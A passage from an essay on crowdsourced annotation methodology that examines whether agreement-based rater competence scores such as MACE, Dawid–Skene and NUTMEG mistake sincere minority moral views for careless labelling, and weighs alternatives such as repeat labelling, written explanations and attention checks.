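WWA is rater i's average agreement with each other rater j on each item u. When raters choose a single answer, s is 1 if the two labels match and 0 if they differ. WUA compares rater i with all the other raters combined. If m other raters gave the same label and n gave the opposite one, c is m / √(m² + n²), before an adjustment for how consistently people use each answer. UQS measures an item's clarity as the average agreement among its raters, with better raters counting for more. All the scores start at 1, and the program recomputes them until they stop changing.

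On the first pass, A raters score 0.83 × 0.96, or 0.80, B raters score 0.58 × 0.62, or 0.36, and the clicker scores 0.65 × 0.76, or 0.49. The final values are about 0.88 for A raters, 0.40 for B raters and 0.55 for the clicker. The clicker outranks every B rater, which the score is meant to prevent.

Repeated recomputing is part of the problem. A divided item starts with a clarity of 0.56, which is appropriately low. But the B raters' low scores then reduce the weight of their dissent, and the item's clarity rises to 0.71. The weighted share of raters calling the item wrong rises from 73 percent to 85 percent. The method does report this share, whereas Dawid–Skene and MACE would normally return one answer. Dumitrache and colleagues also suggest using agreement between raters to find "communities of thought". The three B raters would be easy to find that way, but averaging their agreement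 over all their colleagues hides them.

| Score | A raters | B raters | Clicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the majority label | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Average kappa with other raters | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Dawid–Skene, balanced accuracy | 100% | 69% | 50% |
| MACE competence | 1 | 0.375 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth worker score | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Kappa, Dawid–Skene and MACE rank the clicker last because they give credit only for labels that vary with the item. Someone who always answers "wrong" provides no information about which actions are wrong, however often the majority agrees. The B raters' labels do vary, and A raters agree with every "wrong" label they give, so the B raters get a middling score.

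But kappa and MACE scores rise only when a rater's variation matches other people's labels or a single inferred set of answers. When a B rater labels something differently because of a different view of privacy, the difference counts as error. In this pool, a cut-off of 0.2 on either score would remove only the clicker, which improves on raw agreement. The B raters' scores would still mark them as incompetent, and a dataset maker who weights labels by competence would give their views little influence.

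The scores also depend on who was recruited. If the pool had three A raters and seven B raters, the majority label on the divided items would be "not wrong". MACE would then give the B raters a competence of 1 and the A raters 0.29, even though both groups' answers were the same as before.

### The argument from agreement to competence

The argument for calling such a number "competence" assumes that each item has one right answer, that each rater finds it more often than guessing would, and that raters make their errors independently. Two raters who are both right must agree, while independent errors match only by chance. The raters who agree most with others are therefore probably right most often.

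The same premises support a result about voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters choose between two options independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. This result supports treating a majority label as true, but grading individual raters requires a further step in the argument.

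Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, supply it. They were anthropologists and psychologists who wanted to work out the correct answers to questions about a culture without knowing which informants to trust. In their model, informant i knows the answer to a question with probability Dᵢ and otherwise guesses. For two possible answers, the probability that informants i and j match is

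M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / 2

which rearranges to 2M − 1 = DᵢDⱼ. Each pair of informants gives one such equation, so three informants are enough to solve for three competences. Suppose the three pairs match on 86, 77 and 74 percent of questions. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 produce them exactly.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they inferred from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' scores on the real answer key. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It got the other one wrong because most of the students mistakenly thought the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton.

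The argument is therefore sound where its premises hold, and good evidence supports it. But that evidence comes mostly from questions with known answers, and each premise is weaker for moral items.

### One right answer

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of ways to model disagreement, describes the whole Dawid–Skene family as treating disagreement as noise around a single hidden label. Romney and colleagues make this assumption explicit, and their equations can be used to test it. The equations set the agreement between two raters, corrected for guessing, equal to the product of their competences. In the invented pool, A raters always match each other, B raters always match each other, and an A and a B rater match half the time. Corrected for guessing, these rates are 1, 1 and 0. The first two require every rater to have a competence of 1, so the third should also be 1. No set of competences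 fits all three rates, because the pool does not share one set of answers.

Romney and colleagues test whether informants share one set of answers by using factor analysis, a technique for finding how many underlying differences explain a pattern of agreement. If they do, a single factor should dominate and every informant should score positively on it. The test was applied to interviews in urban Guatemala about 27 diseases. When 24 people sorted the diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the second only 8 percent, and average competence was 0.82. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they call for hot or cold medicines, the first two factors explained 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative scores on the first.

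Romney and colleagues concluded that these people had no common beliefs about hot and cold medicines, not that half of them were bad informants. MACE would have given every one of them a competence score, and a dataset maker who looked only at the scores would have seen no sign of a problem. Running the factor test before filtering would take almost no extra work.

The premise does not require moral realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a right answer constructed by a society could also work, as long as it exists before the vote and does not depend on who votes. The right answer therefore cannot be defined as whatever this pool's majority says. Some theorists also consider cases where the correct vote differs from voter to voter. If moral correctness is relative in this way, Ana and an A rater could both be right about the messages, and their disagreement would not be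 evidence that either is wrong.

Modelers have tried to soften the premise. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* also describes, adds the difficulty of each item. The probability that a rater is correct becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. When β is near 0, even an able rater is right only half the time, so an error on that item says little about the person. This would probably treat B raters more gently. But a "difficult" item still has an answer that people are failing to find, which is a strange description of the privacy items, since nobody in the example finds them hard.

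*Latent Distribution Assumption for Unbiased and Consistent Consensus Modelling* replaces the single answer for each item with a distribution of sincere answers. A rater's label is a draw from that distribution, possibly distorted by error, so raters can split 70/30 on an item without anyone having made a mistake. The weakness of the basic assumption is that it treats each draw as separate and does not capture the same three people dissenting every time.

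### Better than chance

The three informants who matched on 86, 77 and 74 percent of questions could have competences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which would make them right on 95, 90 and 80 percent of questions. They could also have competences of −0.9, −0.8 and −0.6 and be right on only 5, 10 and 20 percent, because the product of each pair's competences, and so their agreement, would be the same. Agreement alone therefore can't be used to tell whether a group is mostly right or mostly wrong. Romney and colleagues exclude the second solution by not allowing negative competence, and MACE does the same by making θ a probability.

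Excluding raters who disagree with others is harmless when the questions are about general knowledge or the meaning of a sentence, because researchers can check some answers against a key and see that people usually do well. They can't do this for moral questions without first deciding which answers are right. Schamberger (2021), in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*, argues that moral realists face a problem here, because if there are moral facts, it is doubtful that voters are on average competent at finding them. That doubt may extend to paid raters, who are drawn from the same public.

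People seem to be reliable about everyday moral questions like those in ETHICS, where nearly everyone calls a plainly cruel act wrong. Moral discussion would hardly be possible otherwise. But this reliability does not extend to every topic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general competence from competence on a particular type of question, and people who are usually right can be mostly wrong on questions where the evidence is misleading. Past majorities accepted slavery while presumably judging most thefts and betrayals correctly. An agreement filter applied to them would have given abolitionists lower scores than their neighbors solely because the abolitionists were right about slavery.

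### Independent errors

Raters on crowdsourcing platforms usually work alone, but that doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence each other can still make the same errors because they share evidence, language and habits of thought. Paid raters from one country may also share schooling, religious background and news. The wording of an item can also bias all their answers in the same direction.

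The invented pool shows how badly the assumption can fail. If the three B raters made independent errors at the rate in their error table, they would all give the same label on only about 24 of the 80 items the majority calls wrong, but they do so on all 80. Three careless people would be very unlikely to agree this often unless they all clicked the same button throughout, which these three did not. The agreement suggests that their errors have a common cause, and a shared moral view is an obvious candidate.

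Shared causes also make the inferred answers look far too certain. The odds of 1,024 to 1 on a divided item came from treating the eleven labels as independent evidence. If the seven A raters think alike because they grew up with the same norm, their labels together may provide little more evidence than one label. Counting the A raters, the B raters and the clicker as one source each reduces the odds to 4 to 1, and leaving out the clicker makes them even.

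Conformity is a separate threat. Hill and Garner argue in *Virtue Signalling and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that a majority among people who publicly signal moral judgments is weak evidence, because people conform strongly in such settings. This matters less for paid raters who cannot see each other's answers than for Reddit voters who have just read a popular comment. But paid raters who know they can lose work by disagreeing have a reason to guess what others will say, so an agreement filter can weaken the independence it relies on.

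### Competence as knowledge of prevailing opinion

Defenders of these scores can give up the claim about moral truth and say that the score measures how well someone knows the prevailing opinion. This is close to the view of Romney and colleagues, who treat competence as knowledge of a shared culture and the "correct" answer to a question as the one its members share. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) states that people whose judgments are closer to the group's central tendency are presumed to know more.

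The reply is reasonable, and it has the advantage that prevailing opinion exists whatever the truth about metaethics. But on this reply, a low score no longer shows that a rater is careless or has poor moral judgment, so it is no longer a reason to discard that person's opinions as defective.

The reply also applies only under some instructions. If dataset makers ask "Is this wrong?", a B rater reports a personal view, which does not show what the rater knows about other people's views. Ana may know that most people would condemn reading a partner's messages. If asked to predict the majority's answer, all three B raters might get all 100 items right. Their MACE score of 0.375 would then be a poor measure even of their knowledge of prevailing opinion. Dataset makers who want to measure that knowledge should ask raters what most people think.

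The theory also has to assume one prevailing opinion. Romney and colleagues require informants from a single culture and say that "preference" data need other models. Later versions of their theory relax this assumption. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) allows for several "ground truths" when subgroups hold incompatible views, and *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates competence and answers separately for different subpopulations. In the example, either approach could in principle give B raters their own set of answers, and they would be fully competent when judged by that set.

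Finally, an accurate record of prevailing opinion shows how widely people hold it. Removing the B raters leaves a dataset in which every sincere rater condemns the actions that raters had disagreed about. If the dataset was meant to record what the public thinks, the filter has made it less accurate.

### Competence models and moral foundations

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) is the largest recent application of a competence model to moral data. It aims to compare language models with human raters without treating the majority as infallible. The labels come from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Raters judged whether a text expresses a given foundation, as "Respect your elders" expresses authority, rather than whether an action was wrong.

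| Corpus | Texts | Human raters | Labels | Average human accuracy | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 33,686 | 23, trained | 128,454 | 67–75% | 76–90% |
| News passages | 54,867 | 654, crowdsourced | 73,001 | 62–64% | 72–89% |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6, trained | 61,226 | 69–76% | 72–91% |

The accuracies are balanced accuracies, and the ranges run over the five foundations. Skorski and Landowska used a Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene, which combines the labels with a prior expectation about raters. For a yes-or-no question, the prior assumes that a rater is right about 80 percent of the time, which weakly builds in the premise that raters beat chance. They then had Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick label the same texts, added each to the human pool as one more rater, and refitted the Dawid–Skene model to get each one's error table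 and rank.

The three models typically ranked in the top quarter of raters. Averaged over foundations and corpora, they missed 19.4 percent of cases where the inferred answer was that a foundation was present, while human raters missed 52.7 percent. When the inferred answer was that a foundation was absent, the models marked it as present 16.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.1 percent for human raters. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically under-report moral content and that the models detect it better.

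The Reddit corpus has only six human raters, so a model in the 100th percentile came first out of seven, which is less impressive than it sounds. When judging whether a text had any moral content, the models ranked between the 14th and 57th percentiles on Reddit and between the 42nd and 54th on Twitter.

A more serious problem is that the news corpus averages about 1.3 labels per passage, so most passages have very little human agreement to learn from. A language model that labels every passage becomes the second rater on many of them, and its own label helps determine the answer it is graded against. This may well have raised the models' scores on this corpus, though the published results don't show by how much.

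The human miss rate could also reflect stricter standards for what counts as moral language. With the average human error rates, a "present" label counts about 4.7 to 1 in favor of a foundation, and an "absent" label only about 1.7 to 1 against it. If a foundation is equally likely to be present or absent before any labels are considered, one rater who sees it can therefore outweigh two who do not. Raters with stricter standards would then appear to miss foundations, just as B raters appear to miss wrongs. The average news rater scores 63 percent, lower than the 69 percent that error-free B raters get on the same measure. A score at that level could reflect carelessness or a consistent difference in standards.

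Skorski and Landowska had an independent expert review a selection of posts in which the models had found much more moral content than people had, and the expert agreed with the models in most cases. This favors their interpretation, although they used only one expert and chose the posts because they showed this disagreement. Some of the published examples are debatable. In one, a commenter condemns a therapist for telling a friend confidential information. No human rater had marked any moral foundation, but Claude marked all five, including sanctity, on the grounds that the commenter treats therapeutic confidentiality as sacred.

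Inferring a single answer is easier to defend here than for judgments of right and wrong, because whether a text appeals to authority depends at least partly on the text. Even so, agreement between raters on the news passages was low, at roughly 67 to 72 percent for each foundation. The software could have modeled systematic differences between groups of raters, but Skorski and Landowska did not use that option because only the news corpus had further demographic information. Without that option, their model cannot distinguish a group that reads moral language differently from one that reads it badly.

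## Telling a minority view from a careless answer

An agreement filter works only if most of the raters it ranks lowest are careless. Checking this requires a dataset whose creators identified careless raters by some means other than agreement and kept their labels. Few such datasets exist, and researchers don't agree on what counts as a careless rater.

### Definitions of spam

Papers on data quality usually call careless answers spam and the people who give them spammers. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) lists several conflicting definitions. Under one, spammers ignore the instructions because they want to earn money faster. Under another, they act intentionally and are expected to repeat patterns, such as pressing the same button throughout. Under a third, they skip the items or let software answer, and their labels are expected to be random.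 Papers on statistical models use the word more loosely. *NUTMEG*, which presents a descendant of MACE, applies it to every departure from the correct label, whatever the cause.

Each definition of spam suggests a different filter. Unpredictable raters are suspicious if spam is random, while predictable raters are suspicious if it is repetitive. If spam is any departure from the inferred answer, the filter will also treat minority views as spam.

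*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites a study by Kapania and co-authors in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. The paper also distinguishes statistical bias from prejudice. A rater whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense but not necessarily prejudiced. Someone from the community that a text is about may know more than the other raters, in which case the average label may reflect prejudice.

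The hardest case for any filter is a sincere rater whom no other rater agrees with. Suppose ten people judge a woman who read her partner's messages. Only Ana, who is sincere, excuses her. Ben, who clicked carelessly, gave the same answer as the other eight.

### A test on two datasets with known spammers

Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. Many of the others had no record of who the spammers were. Some had kept a record, but the data were no longer available, and in three, quality control had removed only one rater each.

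| | DICES-350 | Survey of Mechanical Turk workers |
|---|---|---|
| What raters answered | Whether 350 chatbot conversations were harmful, on a 3-point scale | 16 questions about their experience of crowdwork, on a 7-point scale |
| Raters | 123 | 207 |
| Raters marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Accuracy if nobody is removed | 85% | 81% |

The researchers ranked the raters in each dataset by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth worker score and by average kappa. They then removed progressively more of the lowest-ranked raters and compared the results with random removal. Accuracy is the share of raters whom the filter correctly classifies as spammers or genuine. Removing a spammer raises accuracy, and removing a genuine rater lowers it by the same amount, so a filter is more accurate than removing no one only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers.

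On the survey, no method did better than keeping every rater, whatever the cut-off. At every cut-off, at least half of the raters removed had passed the quality checks. On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than keeping everyone while they removed fewer than 10 percent of raters, and they did best at 2 to 4 percent (about two to five people). CrowdTruth soon did worse than keeping everyone as it removed more raters.

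Filtering also changed the distribution of opinion in the data. Fleisig and colleagues measured entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives an item the same label and rises as the labels spread out. All three methods generally lowered entropy, and CrowdTruth lowered it fastest. The researchers also compared each item's average label after filtering with the average from all raters not marked as spammers. Removing spammers should bring the two averages closer together. On the survey, the distance between them changed little until a filter had removed about 5 percent of raters, and then it grew. On DICES, it grew much faster under CrowdTruth than under the other methods.

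The researchers therefore advise removing fewer than 5 percent of raters on the basis of their labels. This limits the damage from filtering but does not solve the problem of spam. It allows at most six removals in DICES and ten in the survey, so at least 13 of the marked spammers in DICES and 30 in the survey would stay in the data.

The filters seem to have done so badly because most of the marked spammers had scores and answer patterns within the normal range for genuine raters. The minority who stood out gave nearly the same answer to everything. Fleisig and colleagues examined this by adding artificial spammers. All three methods detected them well when they answered at random. When they always gave the dataset's most common answer, on both datasets kappa and CrowdTruth did worse than removing nobody. MACE was perfect on DICES but failed on the survey, where the most common answer was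 the same for most questions, so someone who always gave it matched the inferred truth nearly every time and looked highly competent.

Ben is this second kind of spammer. He scored 0 on MACE in the invented pool only because a fifth of the inferred answers were "not wrong". In a dataset where nearly every item described wrongdoing, he could pass as one of the best raters. Makers of moral datasets can guard against this by balancing right and wrong actions, which takes less work than any statistical repair.

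The experiment's main weakness is that it identified spammers through quality checks, not confirmed cases. These checks combined attention checks, data such as time spent, and the labels themselves. If the checkers looked for repeated answers, they would have marked more repetitive people as spammers, and the finding about repetition would partly reflect the checking. Some marked spammers who looked like genuine raters may also have been genuine raters. Neither dataset contains moral dilemmas, although judging whether a conversation is harmful comes close. On the other hand, every rater answered every item, so each score was based on more data than it would be in most crowdsourced datasets. The filters should do worse where each person labels only 20 items.

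### Cleaner labels and better classifiers

Some evidence from moral data supports filtering. In *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification*, Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues (2022) used three collections of tweets, news articles and Reddit comments that people had labeled for moral foundations. They removed the labels that looked noisiest and found that classifiers trained on the rest scored higher.

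They tried two measures of noise, and neither removes raters. The first is the entropy of an item's labels:

entropy = −Σ P(l) log P(l)

where P(l) is the share of the item's labels that went to category l. Dropping the items with the highest entropy is a form of consensus filter. One tweet, about a man who died after a police beating, received two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and "non-moral", and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is 1.75, compared with a maximum of 2.40 for eleven categories.

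The second measure, the silhouette coefficient, applies to one person's label on one text. A language model first turns each text into a point in space, so that similar texts lie close together. The coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and b is its average distance from texts with the nearest different label. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, s is −0.33, which means that the text resembles those with another label more than those with its own. A low value can reveal a slip of the mouse. It would also pick out Ana, because most stories about people spying on their partners carry the label "wrong".

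Mokhberian and colleagues compared each filter with removing the same share of data at random, and random removal did not help. Removing labels with low silhouette values improved classification on all three collections. Removing high-entropy items clearly helped only on the tweets. It made little difference on the Reddit comments and none on the news articles, where only one person had labeled many of the passages, so their entropy was 0.

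However, the classifiers' task was to predict the majority label, and the researchers filtered the data before splitting it into training and test sets, so the test set also lacked the noisiest items or labels. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90 percent of clear items and 60 percent of contested ones. On 700 clear and 300 contested items, it scores 81 percent. If a filter removes 200 of the contested items, the same classifier scores 86 percent. Random removal does not control for this effect because it leaves the mix of items unchanged.

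The silhouette filter can also change the correct answers in the test. If it deletes labels that disagree with those on similar texts, an item's majority label may switch to the one those texts have. The new answer will be easier to predict for a classifier that relies on similarity between texts. The gains therefore show that the remaining labels are easier to predict from the text, which could mean fewer mistakes, fewer minority views or both. Training on filtered data and testing on one fixed, unfiltered set would help show whether the classifier improved or the test became easier.

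Some of the removed labels were surely mistakes. Mokhberian and colleagues give the example of a protest slogan labeled "degradation", with no visible connection. But another of their high-entropy examples is a tweet welcoming the arrest of police officers, whose labels, they say, depend on whether the rater supports the police. An entropy filter treats both cases alike. The researchers acknowledge that filtering could remove the labels of particular groups and suggest prioritizing minorities' labels. Several of them later worked on *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023), which aims to protect minority perspectives and scores a model on how well it predicts each rater's labels, weighting all raters equally.

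In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object more generally to dropping disputed items. Doing so raises test scores, but users still hold the deleted views and the deployed system will still meet the difficult cases. They estimated how much test scores overstate performance for a classifier of toxic comments. Its ROC AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking) was 0.97 against majority labels but only 0.73 against the settled opinions of individual raters.

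### One correct answer for each group

NUTMEG tries to remove careless labels without removing disagreement between groups. It keeps MACE's division of labels into sincere ones and spam, but replaces the single correct answer for each item with one for each group of raters. *NUTMEG* describes how the labels are supposed to arise:

1. For each item i and group k, draw a correct label Tᵢₖ, with every label equally likely.
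2. For each rater j who sees the item, decide whether the rater spams this time, which happens with probability 1 − θⱼ.
3. A rater who is not spamming gives the correct label of their own group. A rater who is spamming picks a label from a personal distribution ξⱼ that ignores the item.

Fitting the model means finding the values of T, θ and ξ that best explain the observed labels. As in MACE, θ is the rater's competence.

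The NUTMEG paper tested the method on simulated data, where everybody's true opinion was known. The simulation had 150 raters, with 80 percent in a majority group and 20 percent in a minority, and 500 items with two possible labels. On divisive items the groups held opposite views. Each rater had a personal rate of spamming, and spam labels were random. Every item received five labels, so each rater supplied about 17. The share of divisive items ranged from none to all, and the average spam rate from 0 to 25 percent.

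As divisive items became more common, majority vote, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two related methods got more of the minority's answers wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of those answers while losing little accuracy on the majority's. Its competence scores correlated with the raters' true competence at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

The simulation was a favorable test for NUTMEG because it was built on the model's own assumptions. Every simulated group was unanimous apart from spam, as NUTMEG assumes, and the team gave the model each annotator's group. The simulated spammers also answered at random, while the detectable spammers in the 2025 filtering experiment gave repetitive answers.

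Small groups were a problem even under these conditions. With five labels per item and a 20 percent minority, about a third of items get no minority label. NUTMEG can estimate the missing answers from other items on which the observed groups gave the same answers, but this is guesswork about the people whose views are in doubt. In a second simulation, with 10 percent spam and 20 percent of items divisive, a minority of 45 raters needed five labels per item for 92 percent accuracy, while a minority of 15 raters needed more than 15 labels per item. Recruiting more members of small groups is therefore more effective than collecting more labels from everyone.

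The results on real data are mixed. The team trained classifiers to predict how groups defined by gender, age, race or education would rate texts for politeness and offensiveness. They compared the predictions with the full, unfiltered labels from a separate set of raters, which avoids the problem with the noise audits. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority labels, MACE's labels or all the raw labels. For offensiveness there was no significant difference, perhaps because people disagreed for reasons that had little to do with their demographic group.

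NUTMEG protects a minority view when a group recorded on the form shares it, but treats dissent within a group as error. The dataset maker has to choose the groups in advance, and Ana's view comes from her marriage, not from her age or education. If the other women of her age think the messages were private, NUTMEG infers "wrong" as their group's answer and counts her label as spam, just as MACE would.

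Giving Ana a group of her own does not help, because in this model the evidence that a rater is competent still comes from agreement with somebody else. With two possible labels and no other members, the probability that she gives label a is θ/2 + (1 − θ)ξ(a). If she answers "wrong" on 30 percent of items, every competence from 0 to 0.6 fits her labels equally well. For a random clicker who answers "wrong" half the time, every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

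*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups raters by their patterns of agreement, which removes the need for demographic forms. This could find the three raters in the invented pool who shared a view of privacy. It would not obviously help a rater whose view nobody else shares, and careless raters who press the same button would also form a group. Models that predict each rater's labels individually have a related problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) finds that their normalized error rises by more than 0.02 on average with each standard deviation increase in a rater's disagreement, relative to others in the same dataset. The number of labels a rater supplied had no significant effect, so asking Ana to label more items may not make her easier to predict.

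### Asking the same rater twice

A rater's later answers can provide evidence that does not depend on other raters. Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged an item attentively many times without remembering earlier answers. They want to keep differences between people's primary labels and remove slips.

Let f be the probability that a label differs from the rater's primary label. With two options, a rater contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

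r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If a share p of raters gave a label, the estimated share for whom it is the primary label is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

with negative results set to 0. Few datasets contain enough repeats to calculate f for each person and item, so Gordon and colleagues pool items with similar splits. In a large dataset of online comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1 percent of the time on comments that 55 to 60 percent of people called toxic. That makes f about 0.18 and turns a 60/40 split into roughly 65/35.

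Slips seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement about toxicity. An ideal classifier that always predicted the majority label scored an ROC AUC of 0.70 against individual raters' original labels and 0.73 against their estimated primary labels. The estimate is imperfect, though. In 2,662 cases, someone had labeled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could compare the estimate with that person's most frequent answer. The correction brought measured accuracy only 27 percent closer to the accuracy calculated from those answers.

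The pooled method can do harm in Ana's case. Her answer has a 10 percent share, so any f above 0.1 reduces it to 0. The average f in the toxicity data was 0.12. It would probably be lower on an item with a nine-to-one split, but whether Ana's opinion survived would depend on how often other people contradicted themselves about other items. For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate f from how well a statistical model predicts each rater's answers from those of similar raters. They acknowledge that this suits people whose opinions are shared by a group and works poorly for stable dissenters who belong to no group.

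Asking Ana herself again is much more informative, and it doesn't require any other rater to share her view. Suppose 10 percent of people sincerely hold that view and attentive raters slip 10 percent of the time. A single "not wrong" is then equally likely to come from a rater who holds the view (0.1 × 0.9) or from one who thinks the opposite and slipped (0.9 × 0.1). If the same rater answers "not wrong" a second time, the odds are 9 to 1 that the view is real, provided that slips are independent.

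Real raters are less consistent than one might expect. For *Consistency is Key*, 16 crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four language tasks, and again two weeks later. The researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed. On average, people repeated their own answer 74.2 percent of the time, while pairs of different people agreed 66.7 percent of the time. On offensive language, self-agreement was 74.4 percent, which corresponds to an f of about 0.15. The paper cites two studies in which consistency fell as the time between answers grew, so a repeat in the same session may mostly test memory.

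Given these figures, consistency is a poor basis for ranking raters. The 16 people's consistency ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 percent. The standard deviation was 4.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 3 with 200 items each. All 16 had perfect approval records on the platform, so an unscreened crowd might vary more. On a two-option task, a random clicker would repeat about half of their answers and might stand out, but Ben would repeat all of his and rank first.

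Changing the order of the options between sessions would expose a rater who always presses the first button. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) has a suitable design: participants decided ten times over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney, and only the order of presentation changed. The study was meant to test whether moral answers are stable enough to record only once. An attentive person might also change their mind about who should receive the kidney, which a single-session survey would not reveal.

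*Consistency is Key* also proposes combining the two kinds of agreement to diagnose whole items. Raters who disagree with each other but not with themselves would indicate a subjective item, and raters who disagree with both each other and themselves would indicate an ambiguous or difficult one. The experiment did not confirm this. Two experts labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels did not significantly predict either kind of agreement. The experts also hardly agreed with each other, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, so the result may be due as much to their labels as to the proposal.

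Other researchers look for stable patterns across items. Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, in *ARTICLE*, estimate a rater's self-consistency with a language model given examples in its prompt. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical framework to separate an item's difficulty from lasting differences between raters. Both methods could show that Ana has a coherent outlook if she labeled enough items about privacy. But coherent answers don't show that she read the items, because a rater who always answers "wrong" without reading is also coherent.

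### Asking for reasons

Unlike a repeated label, an explanation can show that the annotator read the item. In *VariErr NLI*, four annotators judged 500 items and wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, with names removed, and said whether each one made sense for its label.

Annotators stood by 89 percent of their 1,933 explanations. They had assigned 878 distinct labels to the items, often more than one per item, and 129 of these counted as errors because nobody who gave them still stood by them. If at least two of the other three annotators had to accept an explanation, 236 labels would fail. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators checked their own explanations and to 0.69 after peers checked them. A dataset maker who wanted high agreement would choose the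 peer rule, which could remove labels that the annotators who gave them still defended.

These data also provide a direct estimate of how often labels with little support are errors. When the researchers ranked labels by how few of the four annotators had chosen them, 42 of the 100 least supported labels were errors, and at least one person still stood by each of the other 58. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowdworkers on the same items found 35 errors in the first 100. A random selection of 100 labels would contain about 15 errors, so low support is a useful warning sign, but a filter that deleted the least supported labels would remove more defended answers than errors.

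Ana might write that the partner's deceit, if real, had already broken the trust that privacy depends on. If she accepts this reason a month later, the self-checking rule keeps her label even if nine people reject it. The peer rule would probably remove it, unless her peers were asked instead whether her reason shows that she understood the story. They can judge that without sharing her verdict. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on moral items.

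Applying the method to moral judgments raises another difficulty. In a language task like the one in *VariErr NLI*, a person who withdraws an explanation has usually noticed a mistake about the text. Someone who withdraws a moral judgment after reading other people's arguments may have been sincere both times. Recording the first label as an error would confuse a change of mind with carelessness. It could also reward conformity, since a lone dissenter reads several arguments against her view and none for it except her own. Asking raters to review their own reasons before they see anyone else's would reduce the pressure to conform.

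Annotators' explanations also show differences that their labels don't. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorts explanations from this dataset into categories and measures how often annotators who chose the same label also reasoned similarly. Two people might both condemn reading the messages, one because it invades privacy and the other because it will ruin the relationship. A majority label counts their votes the same way, even though they could disagree about a case in which the partner would never find out.

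The obstacle is time. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, so the four together needed nearly 20 minutes per item. They were also trained, mostly graduate students in computational linguistics, whereas low-paid crowdworkers could copy a plausible reason or have a language model write one. To save time, dataset makers could use agreement scores to decide whom to question instead of whom to remove. They could show the lowest-ranked raters a few of their unusual answers and ask for an explanation. This would give Ana a chance to defend hers, but it would miss careless raters with ordinary scores, who made up most of the marked spammers in the 2025 filtering experiment.

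## Attention checks

Unlike agreement scores, attention checks can catch careless raters without comparing anyone's moral opinions, because the dataset's creators set the correct answers in advance. For example, a rater's views on privacy don't affect whether she passes a check that only requires ticking a particular box. Only some checks are independent of moral opinion in this way, however, and some attentive raters fail even well-designed ones.

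### What each kind of check detects

The simplest attention check is the instructed answer, in which researchers hide an instruction in the text of a question. In an example from *Foreign influencer operations* (2026), a study of how TikTok affects American views of China, respondents read that people have different tastes in movies, followed by an instruction to ignore their own taste and select "Romance" and "Science Fiction". Anyone who picks their real favorites has skipped the instruction. *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* found that such items identify people who also rush, skip questions, contradict themselves and give the same answer down a whole column.

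Nonsense items, called bogus items in many papers, describe something so improbable that nobody should agree with it. *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) used three in each of its surveys and repeated some real questions to see whether the answers matched. Together, the two methods reduced the sample from 339 respondents to 307. A nonsense item catches people who agree with everything, but someone who clicks "disagree" without reading will pass.

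Comprehension questions are about the text a rater has just read. For the item about the woman reading her partner's messages, a question could be "Whose phone did she look at?" A wrong answer suggests that the rater missed a fact the judgment depends on, so these questions can catch misreading as well as carelessness. They also favor raters with good memories and fluent English.

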